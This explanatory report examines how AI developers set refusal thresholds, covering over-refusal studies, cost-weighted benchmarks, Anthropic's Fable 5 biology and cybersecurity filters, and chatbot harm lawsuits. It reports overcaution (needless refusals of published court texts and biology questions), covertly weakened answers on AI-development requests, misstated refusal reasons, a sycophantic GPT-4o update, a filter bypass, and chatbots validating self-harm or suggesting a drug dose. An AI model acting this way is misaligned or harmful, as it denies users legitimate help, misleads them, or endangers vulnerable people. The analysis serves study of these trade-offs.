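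In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20%, just as Texas legislators passed a bill that let people sue distributors of abortion pills. GPT-4.1's rate rose to 30% a week later. The increase for GPT-5 came from only two pages, and models can respond differently to the same prompt, so Dai and colleagues repeated some prompts 100 times with GPT-4.1. It openly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. The increase was probably real, but only its timing connects it to the Texas bill. GPT-5's refusals cited medical instructions and dosages.

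Two weeks earlier, during heavy news coverage of the war in Gaza, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's image in the world had started to rise from 20% to 60%, but GPT-5's rate did not rise. A company worried about publicity would presumably have changed its newest model too, so the increase may have been a side effect of another update.

The models' explanations don't settle the question. GPT-4.1 gave length as the reason for about 70% of its refusals, including its refusal to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, yet it repeated longer pages more than 380 times. GPT-5 cited legal risk more often than GPT-4.1 did. It refused to repeat a page on the "Weinstein effect", the wave of sexual misconduct allegations against prominent men, citing possible defamation. Dai and colleagues compare this to collateral censorship. But a model can learn to mention defamation from its training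 text, so the explanation is weak evidence that OpenAI was worried about legal risk.

Law explains less about refusal rates than the Chinese example suggests. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models identical biology prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The rate was predicted by which company developed the model, but not by the company's country. Anthropic's models had about 21 times the odds of refusing. American companies evidently made very different choices under the same laws.

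Some refusals don't seem to reflect costs that anyone bears. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court uses AI models to translate and summarise documents, and its criminal cases describe sexual abuse and violence in detail. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested five openly published models on 100 of the most disturbing passages from the court's public rulings, 89 of them about sexual offences or minors.

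| Model | Refused to summarise | Refused to translate | Added a warning to the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 0% | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These refusals are almost certainly excessive. The court has already published the text, so a refusal protects hardly anyone. Llama refused to translate 13.6% of the passages into French but only 1.9% of the same passages into German. Neither the harm nor Meta's legal exposure could plausibly be seven times greater in French. Uneven training data is a better explanation, so a model can seem to have a threshold that its developer didn't deliberately choose.

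### Medical warnings

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found that medical warnings had nearly disappeared from AI models' answers. In early 2025 they put 500 common patient questions to models released since 2022 and looked for statements that the model was not a doctor or could not give medical advice. Such statements appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model but in under 1% of those from the 2025 models. The economic models would predict plenty of caution here, because a patient who follows bad advice can save the conversation and use it in a lawsuit, while a warning costs the developer almost nothing.

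The fall is less steep than it looks, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022 and the average for 2023 was already 12.4%. Sharma and colleagues also didn't count advice to see a doctor, which many people would consider the more useful warning. They tested models through the developer interface, so they would have missed any notice in a company's own app.

The differences between subjects don't fit a fear of lawsuits either. Across all years, warnings appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment and 12.6% of those about mental health, but in only 2.5% of answers about drug safety and interactions. Yet an error about a drug interaction can do serious harm and is easy to prove. With medical images, models that made more accurate diagnoses gave fewer warnings. Developers may have decided that better answers needed less hedging, or that users found the warnings tiresome.

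A model that gives no warning might still refuse the riskiest questions, so a missing warning doesn't prove that its threshold is lax. Recent models seldom refuse, at least in mental health. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental health conversations, and 18 of the models refused none. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mainly questions about psychiatric drugs and requests from people writing as clinicians. Claude Fable 5 refused three, all about Alzheimer's and similar diseases, possibly because its biology filters caught them.

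Anthropic's caution differs much more between domains than between its models on everyday topics. It reports very low over-refusal for Fable 5 on ordinary policy, wellbeing and bias questions, but says Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters will block some harmless uses ["out of an abundance of caution"]. The company had the same lawyers and assets in both domains, so it must see a difference in the stakes or in its own exposure.

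A firm might also make its model cautious about discussing the firm itself. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes a model that readily assessed other companies but repeatedly declined to assess its own developer. This observation comes from a single 86-turn conversation, so it still needs a proper test.

### Why a refusal rate can't show excess by itself

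Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless OR-Bench prompts and DeepSeek-R1-7B only 0.3%, but Llama also gave far fewer harmful answers, so the gap in refusals doesn't by itself show that Llama is too strict. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and both models refuse requests and give harmful answers at the rates found in the audit. For every million requests, Llama would refuse about 108,500 more harmless ones and prevent about 294 more harmful answers. Llama would be the better choice only if a harmful answer were at least 370 times as bad as a needless refusal. If one request in ten were harmful, a harmful answer would need to be only 3.3 times as bad.

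The ratio of 370 is too high for ordinary traffic, because few real requests look as suspicious as OR-Bench's. On BOLD, a set of mostly harmless prompts based on Wikipedia, Llama refused 2.8% and DeepSeek refused none. Using those rates reduces the ratio to about 95. Whether Llama is too strict still depends on how bad it is to refuse a harmless request compared with answering a harmful one, which refusal counts don't measure.

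Qwen-2.5-7B refused far fewer harmless prompts than Llama-3-8B and gave no more harmful answers, so it was better on this test whatever the two errors cost. But this doesn't show that Llama's refusal threshold was too low. Llama may have been worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, in which case a higher threshold would have led to more harmful answers.

Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model distinguishes dangerous prompts from benign ones with Youden's J, the share of dangerous prompts it refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions because it refused more of the benign prompts on this test but no more of the dangerous ones.

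J also reflects a value judgement, because it gives both error rates equal weight. It treats refusal as the correct response to the dangerous version of each prompt, but one of those prompts asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be the start of an antidote.

### UtilityBench and the price of a needless refusal

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, put explicit values on the errors. Their benchmark concerns wrong answers rather than misuse, but the reasoning is the same. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs L, and refusing a question that has an answer costs C. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering is worth p − (1 − p)L on average and refusing is worth −C. The model should therefore answer when

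p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L).

If a model earns 1 point for a correct answer to a practice algebra problem, loses 4 for a wrong one and loses 2 for a needless refusal, it should answer when it is at least (4 − 2)/5, or 40%, confident. If a wrong answer to a question about a drug dose loses 99 points and the other scores stay the same, the model needs to be at least 97/100, or 97%, confident. A model that is 90% confident in both cases should therefore answer the algebra problem and refuse the dose question.

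But if the person asking about the dose can't reach a doctor or pharmacist, the harm from a refusal might be 24. The confidence required to answer then drops to 75%, and the same model should now answer. An observer who saw only the refusal couldn't tell which situation applied.

This is the earlier threshold rule in another form. The model should refuse when the chance of a wrong answer exceeds (1 + C)/(1 + L), which equals B/(B + H) if B = 1 + C and H = L − C. A needless refusal incurs the penalty C and also loses the value of the correct answer.

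To estimate L for each of 15,000 questions, Lei and colleagues showed AI judges four questions at a time and asked which would have the worst and the mildest consequences if a model failed. On 1,500 of the questions, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.71 with one from 25 human annotators. Half of the questions have no proper answer because they rest on a false premise or leave out something essential, so a model should decline them. Lei and colleagues set C at 2 and gave each of 20 models a score from 0 to 1 that weights its mistakes by the severity of their consequences.

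| Model | Answerable questions it got right | Unanswerable questions it declined | Cost-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 59.8% | 59.5% | 0.635 |

GPT-5.6 Sol got the most answerable questions right of the 20 models, but scored below the older GPT-5 because it guessed at too many questions it should have declined. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest despite answering far fewer questions correctly. Letting models reason for longer had a similar drawback. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 61% to 77%, but the share of unanswerable questions it declined fell from 79% to 63%.

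These rankings depend on C, the penalty for a needless refusal. They barely changed when C was between 0.5 and 4, but shifted noticeably at 8 and substantially by 16, as models that attempted more questions moved up. The benchmark also favours caution because half of its questions call for a refusal, which is surely far more than in ordinary use. It provides a way to judge excess once someone has chosen the values, but Lei and colleagues had to choose C themselves.

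### What the public and the companies say they want

Surveys are another way to value the two errors. Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, asked 2,564 Americans what they would do about social media posts that denied the Holocaust or spread falsehoods about vaccines, elections or the climate. Most chose to remove the posts, and people were more willing to do so when a post's consequences were severe. Republicans were less willing than Democrats, so a platform that wanted to follow public opinion would have to decide which group's opinion to follow.

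People may also want different things as citizens than as users. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, users preferred full answers even to malicious requests. A survey gives everyone's view equal weight, although a refusal that most people would hardly notice could make a chemist lose a day's work.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a general statement of values published in January 2026, comes close to the threshold rule. It says Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million would misuse them, and help with others even if most senders mean harm. Under the threshold rule, the first kind of task must involve a harm about a million times as bad as a needless refusal, and the second a harm less bad than a needless refusal. The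 constitution also treats unhelpfulness as a real loss, not a safe default.

OpenAI describes its aims in its Model Spec, which since October 2026 has put faithfulness to people's intentions first, within firm limits that the company sets. With GPT-5 in 2025, it also began to train models to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. When a question has both innocent and dangerous uses, such a model may comply partially, which participants in that experiment preferred to a flat refusal. Partial compliance reduces both the loss from blocking and the harm from answering in the threshold rule.

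The change makes refusal rates harder to interpret. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused 1.2% of their Wikipedia pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, but they didn't count replies that appeared to comply while replacing or omitting parts of the text. Half of the 18 frontier models that Weidener and colleagues examined gave hedged, partial help with the most dangerous biology prompts, which a simple count of refusals would also miss. Anthropic's constitution lists giving a watered-down answer without saying so among the failures of an overcautious model, but such an answer would count as an improvement on most over-refusal benchmarks.

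## Biology and cybersecurity limits on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it wrote that the model's filters were "stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes catch harmless requests. This statement is evidence of excessive strictness that refusal counts alone can't provide. Fable 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had yet offered to the public. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes two products that share one underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, whose classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 had some of these filters removed, and only a small group of vetted organisations could use it.

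Anthropic's own apps sent flagged requests to the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user of the switch. Companies that built Fable into their software got no answer to a flagged request unless they had set up their own fallback.

### Who lost most from the launch filters

Anthropic's earlier biology filters were much narrower. In 2025 Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said that the company was trying to block only "the most pernicious" weapons, not every weapon that might kill people. Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, which quoted him, added that Anthropic had tried not to make Claude less helpful than its rivals.

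Anthropic diverted most biology and chemistry requests sent to Fable. It said that it had become concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research and that models had become better at real scientific work. For example, the new model could predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a viral shell used in gene therapy, a skill that might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

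Anthropic estimated that the filters triggered in under 5% of sessions, but outside testers found higher rates. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, two firms that test models, and from Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks.

| Who measured | What they counted | Share that Fable refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
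|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in an index of ten tests | about 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks | about 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

These results don't contradict Anthropic's estimate, because the tests contain far more science than ordinary use does. But the average can stay under 5% even if the filters interrupt most sessions in a few professions. Suppose 4% of users work in biology or security, and all users have the same number of sessions. If the filters interrupt 90% of that group's sessions and 1% of everyone else's, the overall rate is about 4.6%, and nearly four-fifths of the interruptions fall on that group.

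Vals AI's scores show the same effect. Counting each refusal as a failure, instead of letting Opus 4.8 answer, lowered Fable's overall score only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered Fable's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

The GPQA result also shows that a fallback model can correctly answer most exam questions that the filters block, but fallback seems to help less with long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while 17.6% succeeded when the filters triggered a switch to Opus 4.8. If both groups of tasks were equally hard, which the test doesn't establish, fallback preserved about three-quarters of the value, the same share as in the earlier fallback example.

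### Hidden limits on AI development

Anthropic handled requests about developing cutting-edge AI models differently. It said in its 319-page system card, a document of safety disclosures, that Fable would give weaker answers to such requests, including those about building the infrastructure to train these models, without notifying users. The Fortune journalist Sharon Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

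AI researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". The next day Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the filter. A visible filter takes time to build because it has to withstand attackers' probing, whereas Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. That is an advantage, but users who can't see a mistake can't report it, rephrase the request or try another product, so each mistake harms them more and costs the firm less.

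Anthropic may also have had a competitive motive. A developer usually loses a little business when it wrongly refuses a request, but it may benefit from refusing a harmless request from someone building a cutting-edge model, who is likely to be a rival. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its top model for such work while hindering everyone else. Anthropic said the limits would keep it from helping the developers most willing to break its terms.

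The restriction remained after the apology. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still lists a narrow set of AI-development tasks that fall back to an Opus model. AI researchers got a visible notice within days, whereas biologists waited two months for a better filter. The researchers' large audiences probably helped, but adding a notice is also much easier than retraining a classifier.

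### The suspension and the stricter July filter

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's filters. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

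Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic had found in its own tests that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight of the other models tested could write the same demonstration. By Anthropic's account, then, blocking these requests on Fable prevented very little harm.

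This is the clearest evidence that government action made the filters stricter. The threshold rule gives little reason to block a request that adds almost no danger if blocking it interrupts ordinary programmers. But such a bypass had just cost Anthropic nearly three weeks of sales of its best model, and a firm's internalised share of a harm can exceed 100% when the penalty is larger than the harm. Anthropic has an interest in making the report look minor, and officials may have worried more about how the filter failed than about what got through. But Anthropic says government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

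The same post explains why Anthropic deliberately blocks requests that it thinks are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests a "safety margin", and made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. Some of the blocked requests might be harmful after all, and the margin also leaves an attacker who gets slightly past the filter with only harmless material. The simple threshold rule leaves out this second benefit because it is applied to each request separately, while a real attacker keeps rewording a request until something works. Some blocks that look excessive individually may therefore be worthwhile.

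### The August rewrite

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. By then, flagged biology requests were going to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), its staff rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

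At launch, Anthropic intentionally blocked almost all biology questions. If the mix of questions stayed the same, by August it was willing to answer roughly 85 of every 100 questions it had diverted in June. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests had stopped some users' sessions mid-task. It also quotes an observer who joked that even the updated model still refuses basic biology questions.

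Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless questions from "dual-use" ones, which could help either a researcher or an attacker. Only raising the threshold for blocking would also have let through more of the dangerous requests. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally caught these, but it gave no catch rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether some of the 85% came from accepting more risk. Much of it probably came from the classifier's better distinctions, because questions about lab results or school biology are fairly easy to separate from weapons research once someone has written rules for them.

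Anthropic said that doing this work before the launch would have delayed the model by weeks or months. A delay would have kept Fable from everyone, while the broad filters affected under 5% of sessions, and most of those users still got an answer, though a weaker one. Launching early may have been better for users as a whole, even with filters that Anthropic considered too broad. It was also better for Anthropic, which had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch.

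### What professional biologists and security workers can use

The August rewrite did little for professional biologists. Fable still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic then added similar filters to Opus 5.5. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology than Opus 5, so it also passes such requests back to Opus 5.

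Anthropic charges for a biology request blocked before any answer appears, even if the block is a mistake, but not for a cybersecurity request blocked at the same point. It says that the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on its filters, and that the filters produce fewer false positives in biology. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens (pieces of words), a blocked request containing 100,000 tokens of research notes could cost $1. The charge shifts a little more of Anthropic's loss from over-blocking onto its users.

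Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity limits further. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* announced about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters in Claude Code, its programming tool. Some of that drop came from a rule change that let Fable look for software vulnerabilities. The filters still affected ordinary programming. On one coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer limits, scored 60.9%.

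| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Main reduction in 2026 | About 85% fewer fallbacks in August | About 60% fewer interruptions per session in September |
| What Fable 5.1 answers | Questions about health, lab results and school biology | Requests to find vulnerabilities in source code |
| What it sends to an Opus model | Virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design | Writing exploits, penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) and scanning compiled programs |
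| Who can apply for fewer limits | Life science organisations | Organisations and, for the lowest tier, individuals |

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic said the model's safeguards were as strong as before. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the public model kept its biology and cybersecurity filters. Organisations doing biomedical or security research could apply for Mythos 5.2 instead.

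Vetting lets a developer answer a question from one person and block the same question from another. Suppose helping an attacker with virology is 10,000 times as bad as wrongly blocking a researcher. The developer should then block a request when the chance that it comes from an attacker is above about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. If one in 1,000 anonymous virology requests comes from an attacker, the developer should block them all. If vetting lowers that share to one in 100,000, the developer should answer vetted users.

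The vetting takes time and excludes some legitimate users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers. The lowest covers defensive work such as analysing malware. An independent researcher with a paid plan and a government ID can apply for it and should hear back in two days. The middle tier covers penetration testing, and only organisations can apply. They need evidence of their security work, may enrol up to 75 people, and often wait longer than the two-week target because of high demand. The top tier is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

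Biologists have fewer options than security researchers. Anthropic built its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled only its first participants by September. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic had expanded the programme by November, but it was still open only to organisations, so a biologist working alone had no equivalent of the lowest cybersecurity tier.

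OpenAI and Google have also limited the same fields and given some vetted users more access. OpenAI announced special access for selected life scientists with GPT-5 in 2025, and in February 2026 it began loosening restrictions for verified security professionals. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares Mythos with a separate OpenAI security model, GPT-6 Cyber. Google offered an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini, to selected organisations in 2025. The companies' public models seem to differ more. In biology tests by Weidener and colleagues, Anthropic's models were far more likely to refuse.

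### Why Anthropic was so strict

An imprecise classifier explains much of the over-blocking in biology, since Anthropic removed most of it within two months while still diverting dual-use research. But the mistakes were mostly false alarms because Anthropic chose to divert nearly all biology questions. With the same classifier, it could have answered more of them, but it would have missed more dangerous ones.

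Fallback reduced the harm from over-blocking. Anthropic's filter in 2025 was narrow and blocked answers outright, while the much broader filter of 2026 usually passed the question to another model. Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal". But Anthropic also filtered requests from customers who had built Fable into their own software, and they had no automatic fallback. Even with fallback, a weaker answer hurts a drug designer much more than someone asking about a blood test.

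There is good evidence that Anthropic sincerely feared catastrophic harm. Its biology filters depend on each model's abilities, so Opus 5 answers questions that Fable and Opus 5.5 don't. A company worried only about headlines would have less reason to make that distinction, because the headline would be just as bad whichever Claude model had helped an attacker. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to loosen the filters, though these are weaker evidence of its sincerity than they seem. *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes Anthropic's partnerships with six organisations developing medicines and its own drug programmes, but its protein designers were already using Mythos 5, so Fable's filters didn't hold up their work.

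Even a sincere estimate of the risk can be badly wrong. If a mistaken fallback costs a user $1 and a catastrophe costs $1 trillion, blocking is right whenever a request has more than about a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing the catastrophe. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, and a slight change in the guess could justify either blocking almost all biology requests or answering most of them. The main evidence that Fable could significantly help an attacker also comes from Anthropic's own assessments.

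Government action best explains the July filter, which Anthropic built with officials to get its product back on sale. It explains the launch filters less directly, because they came before the export controls. But Anthropic had been working closely with the government since April and may have expected trouble if it released a weakly protected model. There is much less evidence that fear of lawsuits motivated the filters. Neither the launch post nor the redeployment post mentions lawsuits, although a company would be unlikely to disclose that motive.

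### Strictness in a firm that could not pay for a catastrophe

A biological attack could easily cost more than Anthropic is worth, so judgment-proof theory predicts that the company would set a lax threshold. Anthropic set a strict one. The theory is less wrong here than it seems, because the threshold depends on the firm's share of both the harm and the over-blocking loss, and being unable to pay reduces only its share of the harm.

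Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion could contribute to a disaster that would cost $10 trillion and bankrupt it. The firm would bear 10% of the harm. If it bore only 2% of the loss from mistaken fallbacks, its threshold would be too strict, at about a fifth of the socially best level. But if investigators could trace only one in ten such disasters back to the firm, its expected share of the harm would fall to 1%, and its threshold would be too lax.

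A government can correct for this by acting before anyone is hurt. In June 2026 it acted on a report that someone had got around the filters, without a victim or a court case. The penalty was a few weeks of lost sales, which Anthropic could afford but would want to avoid repeating. Such a penalty can influence a firm that could never pay for a disaster. It can also make the firm block harmless work, as the July filter did, if officials punish minor failures as heavily as dangerous ones.

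## Companion chatbots, self-harm and sexual images before and after lawsuits

Governments are slow to notice when a chatbot deepens a teenager's despair, because the harm builds up over months of private conversation. They can act much sooner against a model that might help build a weapon, before it hurts anyone. Companion chatbots, which play a friend, a lover or a fictional character, also earn money from the closeness that endangers some of their users. Under these conditions, the economic models predict that firms will be lax until victims can make them pay. Firms may then become too strict, because users who lose access can seldom sue.

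### Character.AI and the Garcia case

Character.AI opened in 2022 and let people chat with characters mostly created by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long, intimate conversations with some of these characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Google had recently rehired the founders in a deal worth $2.7 billion.

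On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI announced changes meant to keep minors out of sexual conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The company must have started work on them before the lawsuit, because it couldn't have built them in a day, but it may have known that the suit was coming. It later gave users under 18 a separate, more restrictive model and offered their parents monitoring tools.

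In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. The ruling didn't decide whether Character.AI had caused the death, but it let Garcia pursue strict liability, which gave companies with similar products reason to expect higher damages.

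More families sued that year. On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, denied that specific safety concerns had prompted the decision. In a statement quoted by The American Bazaar, the company called the change "the right thing to do" given the questions people had raised about teenagers and chatbots.

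The ban probably cost the company little. Anand said it had about 20 million monthly users and that less than 10% of them gave their age as under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. That is fewer than 2 million declared minors, though others will have lied about their age. Subscriptions started at about $8 a month, and teenagers are presumably less likely than adults to pay for one.

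Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month. Parts of the state's complaint that became public in October allege that in 2025 the site's characters urged users, including children, to starve or injure themselves (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). If so, the 2024 safeguards were not enough. Oberoi could not get the chatbots to repeat this behaviour, which suggests that later safeguards worked better, although one journalist's test can't establish that.

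### A bankrupt firm and its victims

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, listing assets and liabilities of between $50 million and $100 million each (KSL, *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*). It told the court that it was short of cash because of high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). Lawsuits were therefore only part of the problem, and Koebler (2026) emphasises how much money the service itself was losing in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

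The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says it wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, so the buyer would not inherit the lawsuits and people with claims would share the proceeds. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that one bidder offered over $32 million for the platform and Disney offered $20 million for a licence and some other assets. If liabilities are near $100 million and the company has few other assets, creditors will get about half of what they are owed. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

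This is an example of the judgment-proof problem, though a milder one because Google was also a defendant and could pay. The theory predicts that a firm that can't pay full damages will be lax, yet Character.AI had excluded teenagers a year before it went bankrupt. It lost little revenue by doing so, and state governments could ask courts not only for damages but also for changes to how the service worked.

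States also tried to influence the sale. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reports that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions, none of which appeared in the standard contract for bidders. The winning bidder still will not receive the accounts of users under 18, though a new owner might well have wanted to avoid them even without pressure from the states.

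### OpenAI's flattering update and the Raine case

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and agree with almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In May, it explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened other signals that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the new version was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because trial users liked it.

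The episode shows how a firm can become too lax without deciding to be. OpenAI could tell immediately from the ratings whether people enjoyed an answer, but not whether that answer made someone quit a medication or trust a delusion a month later. Similarly, toxic posts can increase the use of social networks even if users don't want them.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide two weeks before that update, so it could not have contributed to his death. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that GPT-4o had validated his thoughts of self-harm over months of conversation. OpenAI admitted the same day that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It later argued in court that ChatGPT had urged Raine more than 100 times to seek help.

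*Friend or Tool?* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) reports that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, customers' complaints about the new model's more reserved tone led the company to partially restore the old model within 24 hours. On 29 September, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents limit what the model would discuss with their children. It also began sending some emotional conversations to a slower, more careful model, and adults complained that they had not asked for this.

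On 14 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns. He acknowledged that the restrictions had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said that OpenAI had new tools and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". He also promised to allow erotica for verified adults from December, but OpenAI later postponed this.

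Altman's statement is the best evidence that a developer over-blocked after a death and a lawsuit, because it comes from the person in charge. The strict period was short, as OpenAI loosened its limits within two months of the Raine lawsuit, while the case was still pending. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced an age check so that it could be strict with suspected minors and looser with everyone else.

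### Drug advice to Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, asked ChatGPT on 31 May 2025 whether Xanax would relieve nausea after a large dose of kratom, a herbal drug. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous but then suggested a dose of Xanax to take if his symptoms felt intense. He died hours later with kratom, Xanax and alcohol in his system. His mother read 40 hours of conversations from the previous 18 months and found that ChatGPT had at first refused to advise him on drugs but later did so in detail. His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026.

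His case fits what Sharma and colleagues found, that AI models' answers about drug interactions rarely contained a medical disclaimer. But a disclaimer would probably not have saved him, since ChatGPT did warn him and may have made the risk seem manageable by naming a dose. The safe answer was to refuse to suggest a dose and tell him to get medical help.

A system that judges each message separately will miss some of this danger. A question about Xanax and nausea looks fairly harmless by itself, but not after 18 months of conversations about drugs. Using the history raises the estimated probability of harm for this user without making the model stricter with everyone who asks about Xanax. But the developer then has to keep and analyse sensitive conversations, and people who use illegal drugs may prefer a chatbot because they think it keeps no record.

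Several American courts have held that a pharmacist who already knows about a customer's allergy, or sees that the customer is going through prescriptions too fast, must warn the customer or stop supplying the drug. The pharmacist does not have to investigate strangers or turn away everyone who might misuse a medicine. A similar rule for chatbots would cover Nelson, who had told ChatGPT what he had taken.

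The ruling in another pharmacy case could encourage over-refusal. In 2002, the highest court in Massachusetts held that a pharmacy that chose to give customers a list of side effects could be liable for leaving one out. If courts treat chatbots the same way, a developer could owe damages for an incomplete answer but nothing for a refusal. The developer might then refuse all questions about drugs, and the people asking would turn to friends or online forums. No published study has measured whether this causes them more or less harm.

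A second family has sued over medical advice. The parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the medication that controlled her seizures (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

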